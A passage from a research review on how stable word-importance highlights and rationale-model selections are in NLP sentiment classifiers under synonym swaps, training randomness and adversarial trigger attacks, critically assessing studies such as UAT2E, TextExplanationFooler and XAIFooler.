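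The fall in the score from 0.1097 to 0.0945 therefore doesn't show how much any single explanation changed. Sakib and colleagues found the fall statistically significant (p = 0.021), but noted that the score includes noise from the explanation method. They limited SHAP to 100 evaluations per text and did not report a rerun on unchanged texts, or separate results for texts whose predictions changed and texts whose predictions didn't.

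### Repeat with another explainer and another model

If the integrated gradients and leave-one-out explanations both change after a swap, the model is more likely to be the cause than if only one changes. But two methods can disagree even on the original text. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applied integrated gradients and SHAP to a classifier for detecting signs of dementia in speech transcripts. For the 20 words that integrated gradients rated highest, SHAP agreed on the direction of the effect for only 11, and the rank correlation was 0.362. Each method's explanations should therefore be compared before and after the swap, and only then with the other method's.

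Zhang and colleagues compared leave-one-out and LIME explanations of BERT on 180 cases from SST-2. The top word changed in 58.9% of cases under leave-one-out and in 74.4% under LIME. They attribute the instability to BERT because both methods show it. That is reasonable for the instability the methods share, but the extra instability under LIME may come from its sampling noise, which they did not measure separately.

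As a simple control, a linear classifier that adds up fixed word scores can help show whether a change comes from the explanation method or the model. Swapping a word in this classifier's input doesn't change the scores of the other words, so if a method reorders those words after a swap, the method is at fault. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used a similar idea when they compared LIME on a linear classifier and a neural network, though they didn't use word swaps.

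Training is another source of variation in explanations. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, trained 200 copies of the same classifier for each dataset, changing only the random seed. The seed affected the order of the training examples, the starting values of the final layer, and which parts of the network were temporarily switched off during training. To exclude other causes, they kept models of similar accuracy, used only texts that all the models labelled alike, and chose an explanation method without randomness (layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a prediction back through the network to the words).

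They started with 10-word sentences in two classes. Every sentence in one class contained the name "John", and every sentence in the other contained "James". For each text, they correlated every model's explanation with the average explanation of the other models. The agreement was almost perfect because all the models relied on the name.

Next, they replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" identified the second class. The models still learned the task perfectly, but for the second class the correlation with the average explanation fell to about 0.7. This figure understates the disagreement between individual models, because an average of many explanations contains less noise than any one of them. If the explanations from every pair of models correlate at $r$, each model's correlation with the average is about $\sqrt{r}$, so a value of 0.7 implies a correlation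 of only about 0.5 between two models.

Absence is an extreme case, but the result suggests that stability can differ between the classes of an ordinary dataset. Loncour and colleagues found such a difference between news reports and opinion pieces. A review without an obvious word such as "dull" or "clever" may also get different explanations from different copies of a sentiment classifier. This is a conjecture, because Loncour and colleagues didn't test sentiment or word substitutions.

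Unlike LIME's noise, training randomness can't create a false difference between two explanations of a single model, because both texts go through the same trained copy. But the finding may not hold for copies trained with other seeds. To make a claim about BERT in general, researchers should test the swap on several retrained copies and report the spread. Yin and colleagues average over three.

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) made 93,510 comparisons on 24 datasets and found that tree-based and linear models had systematically different explanations even when their predictions were identical. Stable explanations in one kind of classifier are therefore weak evidence that explanations will be stable in another.

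### Put the old rationale on the new text

For rationale models, the two-part design makes a more direct test possible. Let $x$ be the original review, $\tilde{x}$ the swapped one, and $s(x)$ and $s(\tilde{x})$ the selections. Suppose that the label changes. The researcher then gives the classifier the swapped text under the *old* selection:

$$c\big(s(x) \odot \tilde{x}\big)$$

If the old label returns, the new word was not enough to change the prediction, and the change required a different selection. If the new label remains, the new word was enough to change the classifier's prediction, whether or not the selection also changed.

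With hard selection, the second result is only possible if the swapped word was part of the old rationale.

The reverse combination, the original text under the new selection, completes the diagnosis:

| Swapped text, old selection | Original text, new selection | What changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| Old label | New label | The new selection is enough |
| New label | Old label | The new word is enough |
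| New label | New label | Either one is enough |
| Old label | Old label | Only both together |

With the invented word scores, suppose a selector picks "very bad" from the original phrase, for a total of −2.1, and "wicked sign" after the swap, for a total of +0.7. Applying the old selection to the swapped text gives "very wicked", which totals +0.4, so the label is still positive. Applying the new selection to the original text gives "bad sign", which totals −1.8, so the label is still negative. The label therefore changed because the classifier scores "wicked" higher than "bad", and the selector's switch from "very" to "sign" had no effect on it.

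The test can also expose a dominant selector. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" changes the label to positive. With the old selection, the classifier would still receive "disappointed" and predict "negative", so the test would correctly identify the selector as the source of the change.

With five labels, the classifier may give the mixed input a label that it gave neither text, and such cases need their own category. In models that use continuous relaxation, the researcher has to reuse the old weights, not just the old set of words. The classifier may also respond oddly to word combinations that its selector would never have passed on, which would make the result less reliable.

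The same calculation is useful when the rationale changes but the prediction stays the same. If the classifier gives the swapped text the same label under the old selection, the old words would still have been sufficient, so the change in rationale was unnecessary. Zheng and colleagues asked students whether the original rationale was still adequate after a swap, and this test checks something similar using the classifier's output.

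## Rationale models when the swap leaves the prediction alone

Zheng and colleagues counted how often an ordinary synonym changed the rationale of two rationale models on the 2,210 test sentences of SST-5. They made every swap their procedure allowed in each sentence and kept only the pairs in which the original and altered sentences received the same prediction.

One model, trained with continuous relaxation, selected 24.9% of the words and labelled 47.3% of the test sentences correctly. The other, trained with policy gradient, selected 23.1% and labelled 43.3% correctly. Zheng and colleagues trained seven policy-gradient models with different penalties and kept the one whose selection rate was closest to that of the continuous-relaxation model. Otherwise, the model with longer rationales might have looked less stable simply because more words could drop out of them.

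### How often the rationale changed

Zheng and colleagues compared the selections before and after each swap, and counted every word that entered or left the rationale.

| Words that entered or left | Continuous relaxation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 77.4% |
| 1 | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 6.8% | 1.1% |
| 3 or more | 1.2% | 0.1% |

The rationale changed in 33.5% of pairs for the continuous-relaxation model and in 22.6% for the policy-gradient model. In most of these pairs, the rationale only gained or lost one word. Exchanging one selected word for another counts as two changes.

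A five-word rationale that loses one word still has an overlap (F1) of 0.89 with the old rationale. For a 19-word sentence, the figures in the table imply an average F1 of roughly 0.95 for the continuous-relaxation model and 0.97 for the policy-gradient model. Ju and colleagues, who searched for the synonyms that disturbed a rationale most, got an F1 of 0.32 after swapping 10% of the words. They also used a different model and replaced about two words per sentence instead of one. But two random swaps would probably still have left an F1 of about 0.9 in the models of Zheng and colleagues, so the search likely explains most of the difference.

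Random noise is unlikely to cause the changes, because rationale models normally make no random draws after training. But a tiny change in the selector's output can change the rationale. In the policy-gradient model, a swap that lowers a word's selection probability from 0.51 to 0.49 removes the word from the rationale.

### At the swapped word or somewhere else

In the policy-gradient model, 78.3% of the changes occurred at the swapped word itself. In the continuous-relaxation model only 29.6% did, and Zheng and colleagues call it "especially alarming" that the rest affected words nobody had replaced. Combining these percentages with the table above gives approximate rates:

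| Changes per 100 swaps | Continuous relaxation | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| At the swapped word | 13 | 19 |
| At other words | 30 | 5 |

The policy-gradient model was more likely than the continuous-relaxation model to start or stop selecting the replaced word, but much less likely to change the rest of its selection. Its selector seems to judge words largely one by one, so it may select "strong" but not "solid". The continuous-relaxation selector depends more on the surrounding words.

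A change in the rationale is easier to defend at the swapped word than elsewhere in the sentence, because few synonyms are exact. Replacing "writer" with "author" in a sentence about the "Legendary Irish writer Brendan Behan" changed the continuous-relaxation model's rationale, although the two words give the same information about the film.

However, Zheng and colleagues' counting method may exaggerate this model's instability. Because they treat every word with a non-zero weight as selected, a rise in weight from 0 to 0.3 counts as a change, but a fall from 1 to 0.3 doesn't. The count can therefore include words the classifier barely used and miss large shifts in the weights of words it did use. Policy gradient has no intermediate weights, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing.

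When the rationale changed at words other than the swapped one, Zheng and colleagues also measured how far those words were from the swap. The distance was about the same in short and long sentences, which suggests that both selectors rely mostly on nearby words, since it would have grown with sentence length if they had drawn evenly on the whole sentence. The typical distance was about twice as large for the continuous-relaxation model, whose changes were often five or more words from the swap. A user who saw both versions would have trouble connecting a highlight that far away with the replaced word.

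The changes were spread fairly evenly over the beginning, middle and end of the sentences, and they came from many sentences rather than a few unstable ones. This is roughly what one would expect if every swap had the same independent chance of changing the rationale. At the continuous-relaxation model's rate of 33.5%, a sentence with five possible swaps would then have an 87% chance that at least one changes the rationale, but only a 0.4% chance that all five do. Developers therefore can't solve the problem by removing a small group of difficult sentences.

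### Which kinds of words changed

Zheng and colleagues broke the changes down by part of speech. For the policy-gradient model, the shares were as follows:

| Part of speech | Share of all selected words | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 33.6% | 42.7% |
| Verbs | 16.6% | 30.2% |
| Adjectives | 30.6% | 20.6% |
| Adverbs | 12.9% | 2.4% |
| All others | 6.3% | 4.1% |

They conclude that adjectives and adverbs are relatively stable because these words carry most of the sentiment, whereas nouns and verbs more often state facts that matter less to the prediction. For adverbs, the experiment's design offers a simpler explanation. The procedure replaced only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and more than three quarters of this model's changes occurred at the replaced word. An adverb's place in the rationale could change only when another word was replaced, so adverbs were almost bound to account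 for a low share of the changes.

The figures for adjectives are better evidence, because the procedure did replace adjectives. Among the three parts of speech that it replaced, adjectives make up 38% of the selected words but only 22% of the changes. However, the breakdown doesn't show how many of the swaps involved adjectives, so their share of the changes may be low only because few of them had an acceptable synonym.

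The continuous-relaxation model was especially unstable in whether it selected words such as determiners and prepositions. The procedure never replaced these words, so all the changes were side effects of swaps elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this instability could hide cues like those in their one-word-or-two counterexample, but they did not test whether the classifier used such cues.

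### How far the result reaches

Both models were small, with about 7.3 million parameters each, less than a tenth as many as BERT, and each took around 15 minutes to train on a laptop. They mislabelled more than half of the test sentences, and the counts do not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. A selector that has not learned the task well may be unstable for that reason alone.

Zheng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability because the more accurate model was less stable on most of their measures. But they compared only two models, with one trained copy of each, which is too few to support this. Loncour and colleagues found that the training seed alone can alter explanations, and these two models also differed in how they were trained. The continuous-relaxation model was trained to a target of 30% of words selected, while the policy-gradient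 model was penalized for the words it selected. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), which covers the same two designs, reports that training was much more stable with a target selection rate, especially for policy gradient. The difference between the models may therefore come partly from how Zheng and colleagues controlled rationale length.

They also don't report how many pairs they discarded because the label changed, only how often each model predicted each label before and after the swaps. For the continuous-relaxation model, no label's share moved by more than 1.5 percentage points, while the policy-gradient model's share of "positive" predictions rose by 5.0 points. Many more individual labels could still have changed, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 10% of the labels went from "positive" to "negative" and another 10% went the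 other way, the totals would stay the same.

The shifts don't even give a minimum number of changed labels, because each sentence appears once in the original set but once per valid swap in the altered set. Sentences with many replaceable words therefore count more in the altered set, and this reweighting could account for some of the 5.0 points.

The main uncertainty is whether the new rationale was any worse than the old one. Zheng and colleagues do not report running the classifier on the swapped text under the old selection to see whether the change was necessary.

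In their experiment, mild word swaps that were not chosen by a search changed one trained model's rationale in roughly a quarter of the pairs where the prediction stayed the same, and another's in roughly a third. So a rationale model does not always keep its rationale when the label stays the same. The result is much weaker evidence that the models had switched to different reasons, because adding or dropping a single word often leaves the rest of the rationale intact.

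### Inserting words instead of replacing them

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, tried to do as much damage as possible. Their program, UAT2E, leaves the original words in place and inserts short strings of extra words, called triggers, between the sentences. It uses the same triggers for every text in a dataset, and looks for the triggers $a^*$ that change the rationale most while keeping the prediction:

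$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{D}_z(z_{adv}, z_x) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_y(\hat{y}_{adv}, \hat{y}_x)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{D}_z$ is the difference between the rationales with and without the triggers, $\mathbb{D}_y$ is the difference between the predictions, and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over all texts. $\beta$, set to 0.9, controls how much preserving the prediction counts in the search.

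The triggers make the text longer, so the program can't compare the two selections directly. It compares the new selection with a pattern of the right length, which it builds in one of two ways. Suppose a four-word text has the selection 0110 and two trigger words go in front of the text.

The *non-target* attack ignores the trigger positions and pushes the selection of the original words as far as possible from the old selection, 0110. The distance is greatest at 1001, where the selector has dropped both words it had selected and chosen the two it had left out.

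The *target* attack tries to make the selector choose the triggers and nothing else. For the six-word text, it pushes the selection towards 110000.

The search for triggers works like this:

1. Fill all the trigger positions with the same starting word and insert them into the texts.
2. For each trigger word, compute how a small change in its embedding would affect the goal, and take a step in the direction that helps most. The resulting point usually belongs to no real word.
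3. Find the 15 real words whose embeddings are closest to that point.
4. Try each of them in all the texts, and keep any that improves the result.
5. Repeat for at most 100 rounds, or stop once the triggers have not changed for ten.

In the main experiments, the program inserted five strings of five words each, one before each of the first, third, fifth and seventh sentences and one at the end. With 15 candidates for each of the 25 words, 100 rounds involve up to 37,500 trials. The search also needs full access to the model's internals.

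Zhang, Kong and colleagues ran 200 tests, one for each combination of five rationale models, five datasets, two kinds of underlying network, two ways of training and the two attacks. Three of the datasets concern sentiment: long film reviews, beer reviews rated for appearance, and hotel reviews rated for location. The other two involve checking factual claims and answering questions about a text. They measured rationales only on texts whose prediction stayed the same, because a rationale should change more when the prediction changes.

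Their most detailed figures are for beer reviews and SPECTRA, a rationale model that selects words up to a fixed limit. They compare UAT2E with hand-written sentences meant to change the prediction, taken from *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022).

| | UAT2E | Hand-written sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 91.67% → 91.13% | 91.07% → 76.92% |
| Agreement with human highlights, before → after | 38.56 → 26.94 | 38.30 → 37.04 |
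| Share of the inserted words selected | 51.13% | 14.91% |
| Share of the old rationale still selected | 58.48% | 83.29% |
| The same, only for words that people had marked | 83.08% | 90.74% |

UAT2E hardly affected accuracy, but about half of its inserted words ended up in the rationale. The hand-written sentences did the opposite, lowering accuracy a lot and disturbing the surviving rationales much less. A model's resistance to one kind of attack therefore says little about its resistance to the other. (The paper calls the last two measures F1 scores, but its formulas divide the number of words that stayed selected by the number selected before, as the table describes.)

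The last row makes the damage look less severe. About 42 of every 100 words in the old rationales dropped out, but the model lost only about 17% of the words that people had also marked. So at most about 17 of those 42 were words that people had marked. The fall in agreement with human highlights probably comes largely from the nonsense that entered the rationale, and less from the loss of good evidence.

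Zhang, Kong and colleagues also examined which words the selectors shifted to. In the original design of Lei and colleagues, the selector shifted towards commas, full stops and other meaningless tokens in 57.0% of the affected beer reviews. In a variant that trains the selector and classifier at different speeds, it shifted to content unrelated to the beer's appearance, such as its taste, in 48.1%. These percentages cover only the affected reviews, so they describe the type of damage but not how often it occurs.

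### Why triggers are a different test

UAT2E inserts text that no reviewer would write, such as "time this same the the" in hotel reviews. The hotel reviews average about 155 tokens (words and punctuation marks), so inserting 25 words lengthens a typical review by about a sixth. The same insertion would more than double the length of a 19-word sentence from SST-5. Synonym swaps keep a text's length and, if they are good, its fluency, so a selector that fails on nonsense strings might still handle ordinary rewording well.

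Some of the tested models select a fixed share of the text, so inserting words can also change which original words they select. A trigger word with a high score can displace an original word whose score has not changed. A synonym swap adds only one new candidate for the rationale and removes an old one.

In another respect, UAT2E has a harder task than the search by Ju and colleagues, because it must find one set of triggers that works across a whole dataset instead of choosing new synonyms for every sentence. Its success shows that the selectors have a weakness that holds across many texts, whereas a search on each sentence could succeed by exploiting a different, unrelated weakness each time.

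The attack also makes errors easier to recognise. After a synonym swap, the old and new rationales may both contain good evidence, but a string like "the the the" gives no evidence of sentiment. Some triggers do contain sentiment words, such as "nauseatingly" in one string for hotel reviews and "ruins" in one for beer reviews, so a selector that picks these words may be responding to their meaning.

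Under the model view, even a nonsensical rationale can be accurate, since the classifier did receive those words. The fault then lies with the selector, not the report of what it selected. The experiments do not show whether the classifier based its answer on the triggers or on the original words that remained. Rerunning the classifier on the rationale without the triggers would help settle this.

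Another difficulty is that inserting any 25 stray words might disturb a rationale to some extent. Zhang, Kong and colleagues compared different searches, including one that draws its candidates at random in each round, and found their own more effective. They do not report the effect of inserting random words without any search. That baseline would show how much of the damage requires an attacker, as the random swaps of Burger and colleagues do.

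### Attempts to make rationales sturdier

Zhang, Kong and colleagues found that training a model to resist attacks on its predictions did not noticeably protect its rationales on the film reviews or the question-answering texts. One film-review model even became more vulnerable. Training the selector on human highlights did not prevent the damage either. Triggers found for one model also worked on others, though somewhat less effectively, so keeping a model's internals secret would offer only limited protection.

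They recommend that researchers test rationales as well as predictions under attack, develop defences, and agree on common benchmarks. They also call for better measures, because agreement with human highlights can stay constant even when the rationale changes. For example, if people marked both "great location" and "near the Pantheon" in a hotel review, a rationale could switch from one phrase to the other without much effect on its score.

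Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, respond more directly to Zheng and colleagues' argument that a selector can pass its own prediction to the classifier. During training, they add a second network that reads the whole review and scores each word, and they mix random noise into the scores. The selector learns partly by imitating these noisy scores, which makes it harder for the selector to encode a label in the positions of the words it selects.

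To test their method, Hu and Yu deliberately skewed selectors towards encoding the label. At one strong setting on beer reviews rated for smell, a standard model reached 79.4% accuracy, but its rationales had an F1 score of only 1.9 out of 100 for agreement with human highlights. Their method reached 82.5% accuracy and an F1 of 58.5. On reviews rated for palate, the same setting left both models with F1 scores near zero (0.2 and 1.1) and accuracy above 80%. Accuracy can therefore stay high when rationales barely match human highlights. These results don't measure stability, because Hu and Yu didn't compare the rationales with those for reworded reviews.

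### Do pretrained language models help?

A language model such as BERT has learned from large amounts of text which words have similar uses, so its selector might treat "writer" and "author" alike. But BERT's representation of each word also depends heavily on the rest of the sentence, so a swap could affect the selection of many other words.

UAT2E provides some evidence about how the type of network affects rationales under attack. Zhang, Kong and colleagues built every model once with BERT and once with a GRU, an older and smaller type of network, and they conclude that BERT makes rationales more susceptible to attack. On the datasets where models select whole sentences, BERT's rationales agreed better with human highlights before the attack, then lost more points of agreement but a smaller proportion of their starting value. In an invented example, a fall from 60 to 45 is 15 points, or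 25%, while a fall from 30 to 20 is 10 points, or 33%. Whether BERT is more fragile therefore depends on the measure, although it also began to select more words under attack, which is a sign of fragility on either measure. They also left most of BERT's layers frozen during training, so a fully trained version might behave differently.

These results don't show how a BERT-based selector responds to a harmless synonym. Researchers are still building rationale models on pretrained language models, as in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025). But a limited search for tests from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of the random-swap experiment on such a model, so the rates of 33.5% and 22.6% are best read as results for two small models from 2021. A repeat would need little computing power, because Zheng and colleagues generated all their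 swaps in about an hour on the same laptop that trained the models.

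## Word-importance highlights when the swap leaves the prediction alone

Most sentiment classifiers read the whole review without a selector, and a word-importance method scores the words afterwards. A word swap can therefore change the highlight either by changing how the model reaches its label or by affecting the scoring method. Most experiments on these highlights require the label to stay the same, and the older ones search for the swaps that change the highlight most.

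### Searching for the most disruptive synonym

Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, wrote a program called TextExplanationFooler. It resembles TextFooler, but it tries to change the explanation while keeping the label:

1. Blank out each word in turn and measure how much the explanation changes. Rank the words by the size of that change.
2. Take the top-ranked word, skipping function words, and collect its 15 nearest neighbours among embeddings adjusted to favour synonyms. Keep only those with the same part of speech.
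3. Try each candidate in the text, and reject any that changes the predicted label.
4. Keep the candidate that moves the explanation furthest from the original one.
5. Go on to the next word, and stop when the share of replaced words reaches a set limit, which was at most 40% in the experiments.

The program measures the distance between two explanations as

$$d = 1 - \frac{r + 1}{2}$$

where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the old and new importance scores. It is 1 if the scores rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are exactly opposed, so $d$ runs from 0 to 1.

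One example is a positive film review that praises "friday - night excitement and milla power". The program replaced "excitement" with "arousal" and "power" with "wattage". The classifier gave "positive" a probability of 0.99 both times, yet the correlation between the two sets of integrated-gradients scores was only 0.18. In a news report, three swaps brought the correlation down to -0.07, but one of them replaced "Rumsfeld" with "Clinton", and an explanation may reasonably change when the story is about a different politician.

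Ivankay and colleagues tested six networks, including BERT and RoBERTa, on five datasets, three of which contain reviews (short film reviews averaging 22 words, IMDB and Yelp). They explained the predictions with integrated gradients, attention and saliency maps, which score each word by the size of the gradient at that word. Swaps chosen by search changed the explanations more than random swaps did for every combination of dataset, network and method. No network was clearly more stable than the others under the two gradient methods, but attention weights were more stable in the BERT-like networks than in the older one.

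They also randomised each half of the search separately, which showed that most of the damage came from the choice of synonym. When the program took the words in random order but still chose the worst synonym for each, it did almost as much damage as the full search. When it kept the order but picked synonyms at random, it did only slightly more damage than random swaps.

Pearson correlation depends heavily on the largest scores, and the program can replace the most important word. Suppose six words score 0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. A swap replaces the first word, whose score drops to 0, while the other five keep their scores. The correlation is then -0.16. A value near zero can therefore mean either that the whole explanation changed or only that the swap replaced a high-scoring word with a lower-scoring one.

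Ivankay and colleagues also compiled fixed lists of the replacements their program made most often. The lists for film reviews included "decent" for "good", "whopping" for "great" and "wicked" for "bad". Applying such a list without querying the model still lowered the correlation more than random swaps did. However, this method doesn't check that the label stays the same, so these results may include changed predictions. Replacing "bad" with "wicked" did change the label of "a very bad sign" in Chen and Ji's example.

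A similar search by Atmakuri and colleagues used integrated gradients, 872 sentences from SST-2 and a RoBERTa classifier with 94% accuracy. An attack succeeded if the label stayed the same but the explanations before and after the change were no longer similar. Synonym attacks succeeded on 67.1% of the sentences, with an average of 1.6 words changed. The 86% in the paper's abstract is for misspellings. Those attacks misspelled the most important word, so a large change at that position was to be expected.

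A large change in the explanation matters less if the synonym was a poor substitute. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) therefore measure the change in the explanation relative to the change in the text, which they assess with several similarity metrics. These metrics supply the denominator in Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio, which is hard to define for words. Ivankay and colleagues' improved attack changed explanations more than earlier attacks did, with more fluent and less noticeable swaps. Clumsy wording is therefore unlikely to explain all of the changes that earlier attacks caused, though similarity metrics can miss a change of sentiment.

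### Stability and word removal rank the methods in opposite orders

Yin and colleagues compared their stability scores with an older test of faithfulness that removes words. Its *comprehensiveness* score is the fall in the probability of the predicted label after the removal of the words that a method ranks highest, so a high score is good. Its *sufficiency* score is the fall when only those words remain, so a low score is good. These are the results for BERT on 200 SST-2 sentences:

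| Method | Stability | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 0.850 | 0.371 | 0.286 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.729 | 0.420 | 0.286 |
| Leave-one-out (placeholder variant) | 0.604 | 0.498 | 0.208 |
| LIME | 0.458 | 0.562 | 0.208 |
| Gradient times input | 0.336 | 0.257 | 0.371 |
| Random scores | -0.343 | 0.202 | 0.412 |

*Vanilla gradient* scores a word by the size of the gradient at that word, whatever its direction. *Gradient times input* multiplies the same gradient by the word's embedding, which gives a positive or negative score. Ranking the first four rows by comprehensiveness reverses their order by stability.

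The removal test favours LIME and leave-one-out because both compute their scores by blanking out words, which is nearly what the test does. Yin and colleagues add that texts with missing words differ from anything the model saw in training, so its response to them may not show how it handles normal text.

Another difference between the tests is that comprehensiveness depends only on which words are in the top group, while the correlation behind the stability score counts every word. A method that always ranks "clever" and "funny" at the top but puts the remaining words in a nearly random order will do well on comprehensiveness and badly on stability. LIME's sampling noise could easily produce this pattern.

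Vanilla gradient is also at a disadvantage in the removal test because it ignores which label a word supports. If a positive review contains the word "hate", changing that word might affect the prediction, so "hate" can receive a high score. But removing it would hardly make the classifier less confident that the review is positive.

On the smaller network that Yin and colleagues tested, vanilla gradient was stable but not very informative. Its stability on SST-2 was 0.860, and its comprehensiveness was 0.196, hardly better than the 0.162 for random scores.

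Vanilla gradient and gradient times input start from the same gradients in the same BERT models, yet their stability scores are 0.850 and 0.336, respectively. Ju and colleagues argued that a changed explanation may simply reflect changed reasoning, but changed reasoning alone can't account for this gap. Much of it must come from how each method turns a gradient into a score. Yin and colleagues suspect that BERT's gradients are often close to zero, and that positive and negative parts cancel out in the multiplication. For "A very funny movie", gradient times input gave every word practically the same score, and tiny changes can reorder a ranking when the scores are that close.

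To avoid this problem, they proposed a method that moves the word embeddings in small steps to lower the predicted label's score, and ranks the words by how far each has moved. Its stability on SST-2 was 0.853, practically the same as vanilla gradient's. On the longer Yelp reviews, the gain over vanilla gradient was a little larger, from 0.798 to 0.832.

LIME's stability on the Yelp reviews was 0.002, so the rankings before and after the worst swaps were unrelated. Much of this instability may be sampling noise, since Yin and colleagues used few altered copies for such long texts.

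### LIME when the top words are off limits

Burger and colleagues designed their search program, XAIFooler, to avoid two of these problems. It compares explanations mainly by their top words and cannot replace those words. It orders the remaining words by how much deleting each one changes the prediction, then tries synonyms and keeps those that make the new explanation less similar to the old one without changing the label.

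In one example, a program diagnosed peptic ulcers from a patient's description, and "joint" in "joint pain" was the third most important word. Changing "gets worse" to "becomes worse" and "regularly" to "consistently" moved it to 11th. The diagnosis stayed the same, and neither swap concerned a symptom.

The IMDB results showed that random swaps did little beyond LIME's own noise. The other two datasets contain shorter texts, and the shortest give a different picture. Averaged over the three classifiers, the share of top words that stayed on top was:

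| Texts | Average length | Top words compared | Same text | Random swaps | Searched swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 230 words | 5 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Symptom descriptions | 29 words | 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Texts labelled for gender bias | 11 words | 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

On the 11-word texts, random swaps did nearly as much damage as searched ones. Up to three words could be swapped, more than a quarter of the text, and the random swaps preserved meaning less well, according to a similarity program. SST-2 sentences average about 19 words, which puts them between the two shorter datasets, so the IMDB result may understate the damage to them when several words change at once.

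Another example shows how LIME's design can change a word's rank. In a tweet that contained both "thinking" and "think", the search replaced "think" with "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first. LIME removes all occurrences of a word together when it makes its altered copies, so after the swap it gave one score to two words that it had scored separately before. The higher score may correctly measure the effect of removing both words.

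These searches change one word at a time and could miss worse combinations. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* (2025) notes that earlier work on LIME followed a procedure like TextFooler's, and examines other search methods. A better search can only lower the estimate of LIME's worst-case stability.

*LIME-LLM* (2026) proposes changing how LIME makes its altered copies. A language model fills the gaps with suitable words instead of leaving broken sentences, and writes exactly one copy for each pattern of gaps. The paper claims this makes explanations more faithful and more stable. However, a language model can fill the same gap differently on another run, so the revised method would still need a rerun on unchanged text as a baseline.

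### A large comparison with few changes from synonyms

Zhang and colleagues at the business-software company Workday ran a much larger leave-one-out study, covering 64,800 cases (six models, 200 texts from each of three datasets, and 18 alterations of each text). The most important word changed in 47.0% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa, but in only 12.5% for the four Qwen and Llama language models.

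Restricting the count to unchanged predictions lowered the rate only slightly, from 47.5% to 47.1% for BERT and from 8.3% to 7.5% for the largest Llama model. The paper concludes that large language models have much more stable explanations.

For word swaps, the breakdown by type of alteration is more informative than the average:

| Alteration | BERT and RoBERTa | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | 83.4% | 19.8% |
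| Reordering nearby words | 69.2% | 22.1% |
| Typos | roughly 60% | roughly 15% |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 2.7% to 3.0% | 2.1% to 2.2% |

(The typo row can be calculated from the other rows and the overall averages if each type of alteration counts equally.) Synonyms and back-translation through German together make up a third of the cases but account for only about 2% of the changes in BERT's and RoBERTa's top words. The headline figure of 47% comes almost entirely from deletions, reordering and typos. With synonyms alone, the language models' large advantage shrinks to less than one percentage point.

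The typos were also severe. At the highest setting, the program altered one in five character positions, which would leave few words of a review intact. Still, the problem has practical consequences. Zhang and colleagues report that auditors of a screening system objected because correcting a typo changed the reason the system gave for flagging a risk.

### Can the low rate for synonyms be right?

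At the lowest setting, rounding down left some short texts with no synonym substitutions, but this alone can't explain the low rate. Even if every text at that setting had been unchanged, excluding those pairs would raise a rate of 3% to only 4.5%.

How the paper counts a replaced top word matters more, but it gives no explicit rule. In long texts, the program aimed to replace 5%, 10% or 20% of the words. Choosing words at random would replace the top word in about 12% of pairs on average, and more often if only content words were eligible. If a synonym in first place had counted as a new word, the rate could hardly have been as low as 3%. Either the program treated the synonym as the same word, or it replaced fewer words than intended.

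The published formula identifies the top word by its position in the text. Read literally, it would treat a synonym in the same position as unchanged, which fits the low rate for synonyms. But it would also count a change whenever the same word moved. Deleting "is" from "jacquot 's tosca is a treat" would move "treat" from sixth place to fifth, so it would count as a different top word. Some of the 83.4% for deletions could come from such shifts. However, back-translation should also move words, and its rate is as low as the one for synonyms, so the formula doesn't explain all of the results unless most translations came back nearly unchanged.

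The figures for BERT and RoBERTa may also be unreliable. RoBERTa's labels never changed, and BERT kept every label on SST-2 despite heavy typos and deletions. Zhang and colleagues don't describe training either model for these tasks, and importance scores from an untrained classifier would not be evidence of how a working one behaves.

Even if the gap between the two groups is real, its cause is unclear. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they compared models of different designs and very different sizes. BERT and RoBERTa have 110 and 125 million parameters, while the language models have between 7 and 70 billion. Among the language models, larger versions were more stable, so size may account for much of the difference.

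### Other evidence on large language models

The stability of a language model's highlights also depends on the task and the explanation method. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) compared the important words in ten prompts before and after small changes that should not have mattered. The average Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.44 for Claude 2.1. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 of the same size had an index of 0.89 for its top five words.

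If the lists in both studies had five words, an index of 0.45 would mean that about three words stayed, and 0.89 that nearly all five did. Neither figure describes language models in general, and the lower one comes from only ten prompts, all unrelated to sentiment labels. All of these models are at least two years old.

A language model can also produce a highlight by naming the important words when a user asks. This answer is a second piece of generated text, and the model may name words that sound convincing but had little effect on the label. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tested this kind of highlight on conversations where a language model had given unsafe answers. The passages the model named matched the annotated evidence with an F1 score of 75.6 out of 100, compared with 91.5 for the paper's own method, which doesn't rely on the model to explain itself.

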